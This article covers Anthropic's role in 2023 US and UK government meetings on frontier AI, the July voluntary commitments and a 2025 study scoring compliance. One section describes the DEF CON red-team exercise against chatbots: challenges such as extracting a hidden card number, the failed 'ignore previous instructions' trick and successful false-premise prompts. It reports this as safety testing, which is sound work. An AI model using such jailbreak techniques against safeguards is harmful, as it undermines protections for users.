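# Anthropic at the 2023 White House, Senate and Bletchley Park meetings on frontier AI

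## What was Anthropic in 2023, and which meetings did it attend?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops the Claude family of large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 it attended several government meetings on advanced AI in Washington and England. The other regular guests were Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all much larger than Anthropic.

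Much of the discussion at these meetings was private. Official documents show who attended and what the hosts announced, but the evidence for what people said in private is usually a participant's own account. Some of the connections people have drawn between the meetings and later policy are inferences.

### Frontier AI

The meetings were about "frontier AI", which means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and those about to surpass them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, solving a maths problem and writing a program, unlike one that only reads X-rays. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 loses that label once developers train better ones.

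A frontier developer is a company that trains such models itself, rather than only using or selling them. Notion, which makes note-taking software, built Claude into its writing assistant in 2023, but that only made it a customer of a frontier developer.

### The company in spring 2023

Anthropic was founded by a group of OpenAI employees who thought OpenAI had become too commercial, according to *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023), a New York Times account of several weeks inside Anthropic. Dario Amodei, a physicist who had led the teams behind OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, became chief executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, who had overseen OpenAI's policy and safety teams, became president. The founders first considered studying the safety of other companies' models. They soon decided they needed powerful models of their own, which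 meant they needed hundreds of millions of dollars for the processors to train them.

Anthropic's staff was small but growing quickly. The company had around 40 people when it announced its second funding round in April 2022, and Roose puts the number at 160 in July 2023. It was probably somewhat lower on 4 May 2023, the day of the first White House meeting.

In May 2021, Anthropic announced a first funding round of $124 million, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second round, which SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) dates to 29 April 2022. He put in more than $500 million, according to Roose, about half of what Anthropic had raised by spring 2023. By then FTX had collapsed and Bankman-Fried faced fraud charges. News broke in February 2023 that Google had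 invested $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, a figure that Mollman (2023) took from the Financial Times.

Those three sums come to $1.004 billion, so Anthropic had raised about a billion dollars when Amodei went to the White House on 4 May. Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic pulls in another $450 million to build safe AI* gives totals from two databases of startup funding, $1 billion from PitchBook and $1.3 billion from Crunchbase. The article also lists a $300 million raise in March, which Crunchbase may have counted separately from Google's February investment.

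On 23 May, nineteen days after the White House meeting, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $450 million from Spark Capital, Google, Salesforce's venture arm and others, bringing the total to about $1.45 billion. A CNBC article reposted by Newsio (2023) put the company's valuation at $4.1 billion that July. Roose writes that a fundraising document leaked to TechCrunch described plans to raise as much as $5 billion for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September, and Axios reports that Google pledged up to $2 billion the same year. By the Bletchley Park meeting in November, Anthropic was therefore, at least on paper, several times richer than it had been at the White House meeting.

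Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware law offers to companies with a declared public purpose. Its certificate of incorporation gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors may weigh the stockholders' financial interests against this purpose and against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. In an ordinary American corporation, directors tend to favor the stockholders' interests because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

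Anthropic conceded in September 2023 that its legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it. The company's remedy was a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic who would gain the right to elect a majority of the board within four years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by lawyers who worked on the design and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as the main innovation on top of the basic legal form. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust was not yet in its final form on 4 May, because Anthropic created the special class of shares that carries the trust's voting rights only when the $450 million round closed. Officials that day met a for-profit business whose directors were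 free to put safety ahead of profit, though no member of the public could compel them to do so.

**Products.** Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) announced the company's first commercial model on 14 March, after months of closed trials with Notion, Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The model came in two versions, Claude and the faster, cheaper Claude Instant, and businesses had to request access. That spring, the public could try Claude through other companies' products, such as Quora's chat app Poe. Anthropic had built a version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because employees feared misuse, according to Roose.

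Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July, ten days before the White House announced its voluntary commitments, the non-binding safety pledges that AI companies made that summer. It also opened claude.ai, its first public website for the chatbot, to users in the United States and Britain. In the company's own tests, listed in Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), the new model scored 76.5% on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, up from 73.0% for its predecessor, and 71.2% on a standard test of Python programming, up from 56.0%. Roose tried Claude and found it roughly as good as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Anthropic said that thousands of businesses were using its models by then, but the company was still far from widely known.

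Here are the four companies side by side:

| Company | Employees | Money | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 160 (July 2023) | about $1.0 billion raised (4 May 2023); about $1.45 billion (end of May 2023) | Claude (March 2023) |
| OpenAI | 375 (January 2023); about 770 (November 2023) | $11.3 billion raised (May 2023) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| Microsoft | about 221,000 (June 2023) | $52.9 billion in revenue (January–March 2023) | Bing's chat mode (February 2023) |
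| Google (Alphabet) | 190,234 (December 2022) | $69.8 billion in revenue (January–March 2023) | Bard (March 2023) |

The money column mixes two kinds of figure because the companies had different sources of funding. Microsoft and Google paid for AI research out of sales, while the two startups depended on investors. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was $28 million, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT's wild first year*, which is also the source for the November headcount. OpenAI's earlier headcount comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported by Observer.

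The $11.3 billion figure for OpenAI may overstate the money it had received. Business 2 Community took the figure from Crunchbase, and most of it appears to be Microsoft's investment of January 2023, which Fortune described as "as much as" $10 billion. Even so, OpenAI had several times Anthropic's funding and more than twice its staff.

Anthropic was far smaller than Google and Microsoft. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than a thousand times as many employees (Alphabet, 2024). At the sales rate reported in AIwire's *Google’s Alphabet Announces First Quarter 2023 Results* (2023), Alphabet took in as much in a day and a half as Anthropic had raised since its founding. Based on the revenue in its quarterly filing, Microsoft took in that amount in about two days.

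The four companies also had financial ties. Google owned part of Anthropic, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, so each startup met government officials alongside one of its investors.

### The meetings

Anthropic's main appearances before the two governments in 2023 were these:

| Date | Meeting and host | For Anthropic | Open or closed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | White House meeting on AI risks; Vice President Kamala Harris | Dario Amodei | Closed, with an official summary | Pledge, but only to keep talking |
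| 21 July | White House announcement of the voluntary commitments; President Joe Biden | Dario Amodei | Public announcement after private talks | Pledge |
| 25 July | Hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee; Senator Richard Blumenthal | Dario Amodei | Open | Advice (testimony) |
| 13 September | First AI Insight Forum; Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues | Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy | Closed | Advice |
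| 1–2 November | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; UK government | Dario Amodei | Mostly closed, with published statements | Declaration, by governments only |
| 6 December | AI Insight Forum on the gravest risks of AI; the same four senators | Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief scientist | Closed | Advice |

Anthropic took part in two of the nine AI Insight Forums, closed meetings of senators and invited experts held from September to December. The UK government held the first international summit on the safety of frontier AI at Bletchley Park, the country house in Buckinghamshire where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

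The records of these meetings vary in detail. For the 4 May meeting, the White House published a full list of participants, with Amodei among four chief executives (Meta's was not there), and a few paragraphs on the topics, but attributed no remarks to the executives. For Bletchley, the UK government added a list of confirmed governments and organisations to *AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. Axios published a photo whose caption identifies Clark arriving for a Senate AI forum in September, when Schumer held only one. The photo is good evidence that Clark attended, but it doesn't show what he said. Of the American meetings, only the 25 July hearing left a public record of Anthropic's remarks, because senators questioned Amodei in public and on the record.

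None of these meetings could make law. A US federal statute needs the approval of both houses of Congress and, normally, the president's signature. Harris and Biden could press companies for voluntary commitments, but these create no new legal duties. A subcommittee hearing gathers testimony that senators may use in a bill. The Insight Forums were even further from legislation, since Schumer and his colleagues ran them outside the committees that draft and amend bills.

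Both governments and companies attended the Bletchley meeting. Its main product, the Bletchley Declaration, described the risks of frontier AI and the signatories' intention to work together on them. The declaration was not a treaty, and neither Anthropic nor any other company signed it.

One American measure that autumn did have legal force. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on AI. He issued it without a vote in Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked it the same way in January 2025.

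## Who was invited to the White House in May 2023, and who was not?

Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* reports that Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, invited the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to the 4 May meeting. She proposed "a frank discussion of the risks we each see" in current and near-term AI, ways to reduce those risks, and ways for the government and the companies to work together.

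White House officials briefed reporters on condition of anonymity the evening before the meeting. The White House transcript is titled *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). A reporter asked whether this was the first meeting with these chief executives during the current AI boom, and an official said they believed it was but would check. Another reporter asked whether the meeting would cover ways to regulate AI. The official replied that Congress needed to act, but didn't say whether regulation was on the agenda.

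### The meeting

Harris led the meeting, which lasted two hours, according to Fin24's *White House tells tech CEOs they have 'moral duty' on AI* (2023). The White House listed these participants in its readout, the official summary it published afterwards:

- **Companies:** Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Satya Nadella (Microsoft) and Sundar Pichai (Google and Alphabet).
- **Senior officials besides Harris:** Prabhakar; Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo; chief of staff Jeff Zients and his deputy Bruce Reed; senior adviser Mike Donilon; national security adviser Jake Sullivan; domestic policy adviser Susan Rice; Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council; and White House counsel Stuart Delery.

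President Biden briefly joined the meeting. He said he hoped the group could "educate us" on what would best protect society, and told the executives their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to SecurityWeek's *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks*, which drew partly on a video posted online.

The readout lists three topics: the need for companies to be more transparent with policymakers and the public about their AI systems; how to evaluate whether those systems are safe, secure and effective; and the security of those systems against attackers.

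The only thing the companies agreed to do was "continue engaging with the Administration". They also agreed with the officials that safeguards needed more work, but the readout contains no deadline or specific measure. Officials called on the companies to follow two existing voluntary documents: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of White House principles on matters such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. The readout doesn't record any company's answer.

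Harris (2023) took a firmer tone in her own *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, writing that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe and that the administration was prepared to advance new regulations and support new legislation. She expected follow-up "in the weeks to come". Fortune (2023) reported that by 20 June, top officials were meeting two or three times a week on AI while Zients' office prepared a set of federal actions. The companies made their voluntary commitments a month later.

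Fox Business' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris* reports that none of the four companies would give Fox News Digital details. Google didn't respond, Microsoft said it had "nothing to share" and OpenAI declined. Anthropic turned down an interview and sent one sentence, saying it was honored to have attended and looked forward to continuing the conversation. Pichai answered "yes" when reporters asked him, as he left the White House, if the meeting had been productive. The public therefore has only the government's version of the meeting, apart from Biden's filmed remarks.

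### The guest list

Mark Zuckerberg's absence surprised some observers because Meta was investing heavily in AI. An administration official told CNN that the White House left Meta out because it wanted firms "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side", as SC Magazine's *White House meeting pushes 'Responsible AI' via cajoling, DEFCON and policies* reports.

That is one remark by an unnamed official, and the written description was different. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023), published on the morning of the meeting, called the guests "four American companies at the forefront of AI innovation" and did not mention consumer products. Here is how the guests and five possible guests stood that week:

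| Company | Country | Main generative AI offering on 4 May 2023 | At the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | ChatGPT, for the public | Yes |
| Microsoft | US | Bing's chat mode, for the public, using OpenAI's technology | Yes |
| Google | US | Bard, for the public | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Claude, for businesses on request; public access through other companies' apps | Yes |
| Meta | US | LLaMA, a language model for researchers | No |
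| Amazon | US | Titan models, in a limited preview for cloud customers | No |
| Inflection | US | Pi, a public chatbot released on 2 May | No |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses | No |
| Stability AI | UK | Stable Diffusion, a public image generator | No |

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google fit the official's criterion easily. *White House is working with hackers to 'jailbreak' ChatGPT's safeguards* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article of 10 May, lists ChatGPT, Bing and Bard as the chatbots readers might have tried. Microsoft's place depended partly on OpenAI's models, but the official was talking about products, and Microsoft had one that millions of people could use.

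The criterion also explains Meta's absence fairly well. Meta had a large research laboratory and had put AI into its existing products, but had no generative AI product comparable to ChatGPT. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the company would commercialise the technology by December. It also cites an internal Meta memo, obtained by Reuters, in which executives discussed how the company had been late to adopt the hardware needed for AI development.

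Amazon had hundreds of millions of shoppers and the Alexa voice assistant, but its new language models were still in preview. Inflection is harder to classify because it was a small American startup with a consumer chatbot, Pi. But Pi came out two days before the meeting, probably too late to affect the guest list. Cohere fails the consumer test because it sold to businesses, and as a Canadian company it also falls outside the fact sheet's description.

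Stability AI had a well-known consumer product, but it was British and known for images rather than text. The same fact sheet lists it among the "leading AI developers" that had agreed to a public test of their models, so officials did not consider the four guests the only leaders.

Of the companies invited, Anthropic fits the consumer test worst. It did not yet have a public website for Claude, and Fox described it that week as a startup "working on its own chatbot", although Claude was already on sale. If consumer reach had been decisive, Anthropic would have been left out along with Meta. The official did say "especially", which leaves room for a company that led in some other way, and Anthropic's claim to lead rested on the quality of its models.

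Another possible explanation is business ties. *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) describes the guests as Google, Microsoft and "two influential startups they support". The list matches those two partnerships exactly. But no official gave this as a reason, and the match could simply be because Google and Microsoft had invested in the startups with the strongest models.

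White House guest lists don't always follow market position. Mollman recalls that Tesla, the leading maker of electric cars, was absent from a 2021 White House meeting on electric vehicles. When asked why, the press secretary pointed out that the guests were the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members.

Meta's exclusion soon stopped reflecting its standing. Kantrowitz, in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Coming for Sam Altman and OpenAI*, writes that Meta rapidly shipped competing products after the meeting, including the language model Llama 2. He suggests that the official's words stung, but Bosworth's December target shows that Meta already had such plans. Kantrowitz's description of the meeting mentions Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which suggests how little known Anthropic was.

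The meeting also had no guests from outside the industry. Harris met consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders in July, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

### The DEF CON exercise

On 4 May, the administration promised $140 million for seven new AI research institutes and said it would publish draft rules on federal agencies' use of AI. It also announced that several AI companies had agreed to let the public red-team their models at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.

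The White House announced the agreement that morning, before the executives arrived, so it did not come out of the meeting. The idea went back to a March workshop in Texas where community college students tried to hack an AI model. Sven Cattell, founder of DEF CON's AI Village, and Austin Carson, president of the nonprofit SeedAI, helped run the workshop, and O'Brien reports that government officials noticed the idea there.

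CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the event, says the White House's involvement was necessary to persuade the companies to take part. "Getting them here the first time was hard," Cattell said.

The May list of companies for the public test named Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta had joined by August, so Meta's models were good enough for the test even though its chief executive had not been at the White House meeting. Microsoft had a lesser role. AI Village listed the other six original companies as suppliers of models "with participation from Microsoft", and the final count of eight models matches the number of companies excluding Microsoft.

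Anthropic's Jack Clark told O'Brien that third parties would need to assess AI systems before and after release, and that red-teaming was one way to do it. At the event, Anthropic policy official Michael Sellitto gave CyberScoop a more practical reason for taking part: "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale."

The exercise ran from 11 to 13 August. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to try as many of 21 challenges as they could, according to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number and making a model get a calculation wrong, invent a place or claim that some groups of people are worth less than others. The organisers hid the models' names. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation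 to judges, who awarded points.

2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 of these, and the judges accepted 2,702, according to *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of initial data. That is 42% of submissions and 15.5% of all conversations. The slides' figure of 45.39% for submissions doesn't match the two totals.

**Results.** The organisers had promised a full report for February 2024 and released it on 3 April. The success rates varied a lot by challenge, as ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports:

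| Challenge | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty maths | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| Claiming that one group of people is less valuable | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 20% |

Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a familiar trick, failed all 580 times. Asking a question that contained a false assumption worked much better. When a participant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot accepted the premise and described the country's large reserves of ore.

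People submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so a rate of 76% means that the judges usually agreed with them, not that the models got three out of four sums wrong. The judges also disagreed among themselves. When one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, the judges couldn't settle whether that was a failure.

The results also can't show how safe Claude was. According to the report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) quotes at length, the published data did not identify the company behind each answer, and the models were not equivalent. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra protections. CyberScoop had expected the report to leave out comparisons between companies, and Cattell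 said the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". In May the White House had said the exercise would give the public "critical information" about these models. The public learned about the weaknesses of chatbots in general, but couldn't use the results to choose between them.

The companies got more out of the red-teaming event. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House post published later that August, Alan Mislove of Prabhakar's office wrote that the organisers planned to give the companies the data so they could improve their models. He thought the event had shown that outside red-teaming could work at a large scale. He also said it fitted the July commitments, which included security testing by independent experts.

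Heather Frase of Georgetown University had warned in May 2023 that a one-time event might be less thorough than a long audit, and the organisers changed the format the next year. Participants in 2023 had looked for single examples of bad behavior, according to AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, and in 2024 the organisers wanted proper evaluations and written reports of flaws. At the second event, 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). They did not test Claude or the models of the other three companies from the White House meeting.

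## What did Anthropic promise the White House in July 2023, and did it keep the promises?

On 21 July 2023, Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce that they had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. The White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All four companies from the May meeting took part, as did Meta, which officials had left out in May.

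Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

On the published evidence, Anthropic did most of what it promised. But some of the promises covered things it was already doing, and one covered a kind of product it didn't make.

### Who wrote the text?

Little is public about the drafting. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story from the day of the announcement, describes the safeguards as "brokered by" the administration, and the White House said it had "secured" them. Both words suggest that officials led the process, but neither shows who proposed or objected to particular sentences. The document names no author. The commitments probably came out of the frequent White House meetings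 on AI that Fortune had reported in June.

The wording contains a few hints of industry influence. The promise to label AI-generated audio exempts the default voices of AI assistants. Amazon, which sells a voice assistant, might have asked for this, but that is a guess. The text also commits the companies to research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. Anthropic worked on interpretability, but so did other laboratories, and no public evidence connects any sentence of the document to Anthropic.

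### Which models did the commitments cover?

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its scope clause limits any commitment that mentions particular models to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of the released models that marked this frontier.

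The clause names Claude 2, which was then ten days old. The other models it lists belonged to OpenAI, Google and Amazon. It lists none from Meta or Inflection, but it gives the models only as examples.

The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than Claude 2 and competing models, so on the day Anthropic made the promises, they covered none of its released models.

The word "current" was also a problem. If it meant the frontier at the time of each new release, a company could stay out of scope indefinitely by releasing models slightly weaker than the market leader's. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the White House changed the clause in September to cover models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced. This suited the second group of signatories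 better, since a company whose best model was well behind GPT-4 could now have a model in scope.

The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking whether the companies comply.

### The eight commitments

**1. Red-teaming.** The companies promised that their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major public release in scope. The tests would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. An outsider can check whether a company has published evidence of such tests, but the text doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Anthropic was already doing some of this.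 In May it had agreed to supply a model for the DEF CON exercise. Wang and colleagues later counted both that exercise and Anthropic's work with outside biosecurity experts as external red-teaming.

**2. Information sharing.** The companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The one concrete duty was to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that they ran themselves and through which they could fulfil that duty.

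Sharing with the government took longer. Anthropic later signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US AI safety institute access to new models before and after release. Anthropic couldn't have done this in July 2023 because the institute didn't exist yet.

**3. Security of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. The companies promised to limit access to people whose jobs required it, to set up a program for detecting insider threats and to keep the weights in a secure environment. These measures are fairly specific, but outsiders can't easily verify them, and publishing every detail would help thieves. Anthropic described some of its own measures in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published two months later.

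**4. Rewards for reporting flaws.** The companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses in their models, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programs. The evidence for Anthropic's program dates from 2024, when it described an invitation-only scheme for finding safety problems in its models. It later extended the scheme to universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many topics. Anthropic may therefore have started offering bounties after making the promise.

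**5. Labelling AI-generated audio and images.** The companies promised to add watermarks, records of origin or both, and to build tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given image or recording. Claude then produced only text, so Anthropic had nothing to label. Anthropic has since given Claude a spoken voice, which probably falls under the promise's exception for AI assistants' voices. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was preparing to comply with watermarking laws by their deadlines.

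**6. Public reporting.** The companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model release in scope, covering the model's capabilities, limitations, safety tests and societal risks. This is the only one of the eight commitments mainly about publication, so it is easy to check. The one large exception is that companies had to disclose tests for dangerous capabilities only where they judged it responsible. Anthropic was already doing part of this, having published some of Claude 2's test scores when it released the model.

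**7. Research on societal risks.** The companies would "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Anthropic had been doing safety research from the start. In 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles.

The rest of this commitment is so vague that it is hard to imagine what would break it. For example, in an archived version of its website labelled November 2024, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train models on users' prompts or Claude's answers. In the July 2026 version, it wrote instead that customers could opt out of training. Most people would consider that a step backwards for privacy, but the commitment sets no baseline for measuring "advancing".

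**8. Society's greatest challenges.** The companies agreed to support developing AI that could help with problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks. They also agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology. The commitment sets no minimum level of support, and it is unclear whether selling a model to a hospital or a drug company would count.

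### How did Anthropic score?

Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, scored all 16 companies on how well their public record matched the commitments. They divided the document into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: secure storage, detection of insider threats and limits on access. A company received one point for an indicator if its own publications contained enough evidence, and zero otherwise.

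The researchers used only material that the companies had released by 31 December 2024. They collected policies, technical reports and blog posts by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything they had missed. Two of the four researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the rest until they agreed. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

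Anthropic came second, with 24 of the 30 points. OpenAI was first with 25. These are their scores for each commitment:

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Labelling audio and images | 100% | 100% | 92% |
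| Public reporting | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 80% | 83% | 53% |

Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) came next, so the four companies at the May meeting had the four highest scores. Apple was last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The paper's summary puts the average at 17% and its results table puts it at 23%, because the summary counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while the table gives it full marks. Scores were little better for rewarding people who report flaws, where eight companies got zero, even though a company that wants people to use its bounty program has good reason to advertise it.

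Anthropic's score includes four points it received by default for labelling audio and images, because it made no audio or image models. Without those indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%, which is a small change. The default points affect the 92% average more, since half of the companies had no such models either.

Anthropic missed six indicators. It had described its tools for managing access but had not specifically said that it restricted access to model weights. The researchers found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team, though only Google and Inflection received that point. They also found nothing on advancing privacy.

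Anthropic lost the other three points on the commitment about society's greatest challenges. It had run a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers decided that this didn't improve the public's understanding of AI. No company received the point for public understanding. Anthropic's courses on using Claude didn't count as education for students and workers because they weren't aimed at those groups.

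On its website, Anthropic mentioned Pfizer's use of Claude in cancer research and BrainBox AI's work on cutting the energy use of buildings. Both companies are customers using a product, and the researchers distinguished commercial services from support for research. The zero is therefore partly due to how they interpreted a loosely worded promise. Anthropic has since announced programs that seem closer to what it had promised. The July 2026 version of its website lists a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility, and a project to train more than 100,000 teachers. These came after the study's cutoff, and the only evidence for them here is Anthropic's own description.

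The scores are a fair measure of what companies had disclosed, but a company's conduct could have been better or worse than its disclosures suggested. Only the commitment on public reporting clearly required companies to publish their work, so a company could have kept the other promises without leaving public evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, especially for security. A company could also have received a point for a practice it described but mostly didn't carry out. Anthropic got its point for detecting insider threats because its RSP indicated that it had a program to do so, and nobody tested whether the program worked.

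Some points were easy to get. The researchers credited all 16 companies with joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. They also gave a company credit for helpful steps even when its other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

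The researchers may not have applied quite the same standard to every company. They denied Amazon the point for red-teaming all the listed risks because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or tool use. They gave Anthropic the point, but their explanation mentions neither. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with testing for autonomous replication, so the standard may have differed only on tool use.

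The scores' biggest limitation is that they can't show whether the commitments changed anything. A company that had been red-teaming its models since 2022 would get the same points as one that started because of its promise to Biden. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly so the public can see what they did differently.

They also compare their results with an earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, who asked the first seven companies for their accounts a year after the announcement. All except Inflection replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. The two assessments largely agree, though both rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

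### What happened to the commitments on Anthropic's website?

In late 2024, Anthropic created a page about all its voluntary commitments. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* puts the total at 72 promises over 16 months. The oldest archived version of the page is from November 2024. If the page went up that month, the 16 months began with the White House commitments in July 2023.

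On 6 March 2025, People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. It cited The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Anthropic's Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honor the commitments.

The deletion came within weeks of Trump revoking Biden's executive order on AI. The timing is the only evidence that Anthropic was distancing itself from the previous administration. Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not cancel the companies' commitments.

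Anthropic later put the commitments back, listing them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments in a version of the page dated 28 August 2025. The archived version labelled 19 November 2024 also lists them, but that date can't be right for the whole page, because it mentions a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025. Anthropic must have saved that version either shortly before it deleted the commitments or after it restored them, so the version doesn't show how long they were missing.

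The restored entry gives little detail. Most sections of the page end with a note on which commitments they relate to, such as a G7 code of conduct or the pledges companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In the August 2025 version, none of those notes mentions the 2023 White House commitments. A reader can see that Anthropic still acknowledges them, but has to work out which of its activities are meant to fulfil them.

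Wang and colleagues nevertheless praise the page as an example for other companies because it connects commitments with actions. That praise is fair for most of the list. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Anthropic also answered questions about how it tests its models by referring to sections of the page. Those sections are Anthropic's own descriptions, with no outside check.

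### Were the promises cheap?

*Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) defends the commitments, though it acknowledges that critics could easily call them "too weak, too vague, and too late". The European Union was then close to passing a law that would place requirements on AI developers, while the American companies had agreed to work on many of the same problems without any legal risk.

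The objection is mostly right about Anthropic. The company was already doing safety research and some red-teaming, it had no images or audio to label, and its existing models were out of scope. The commitments also gave a small company a public appearance with the president, with few obvious downsides.

The seven companies that signed in July scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think a better explanation is that those companies' practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, their high scores reflect which companies the White House approached first more than what the promises achieved.

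Running a bounty program took Anthropic money and staff, and letting a government institute test a model before release meant giving outsiders early access to a valuable product. But the July text didn't require that access, and Anthropic agreed to it later in a separate arrangement with the institute.

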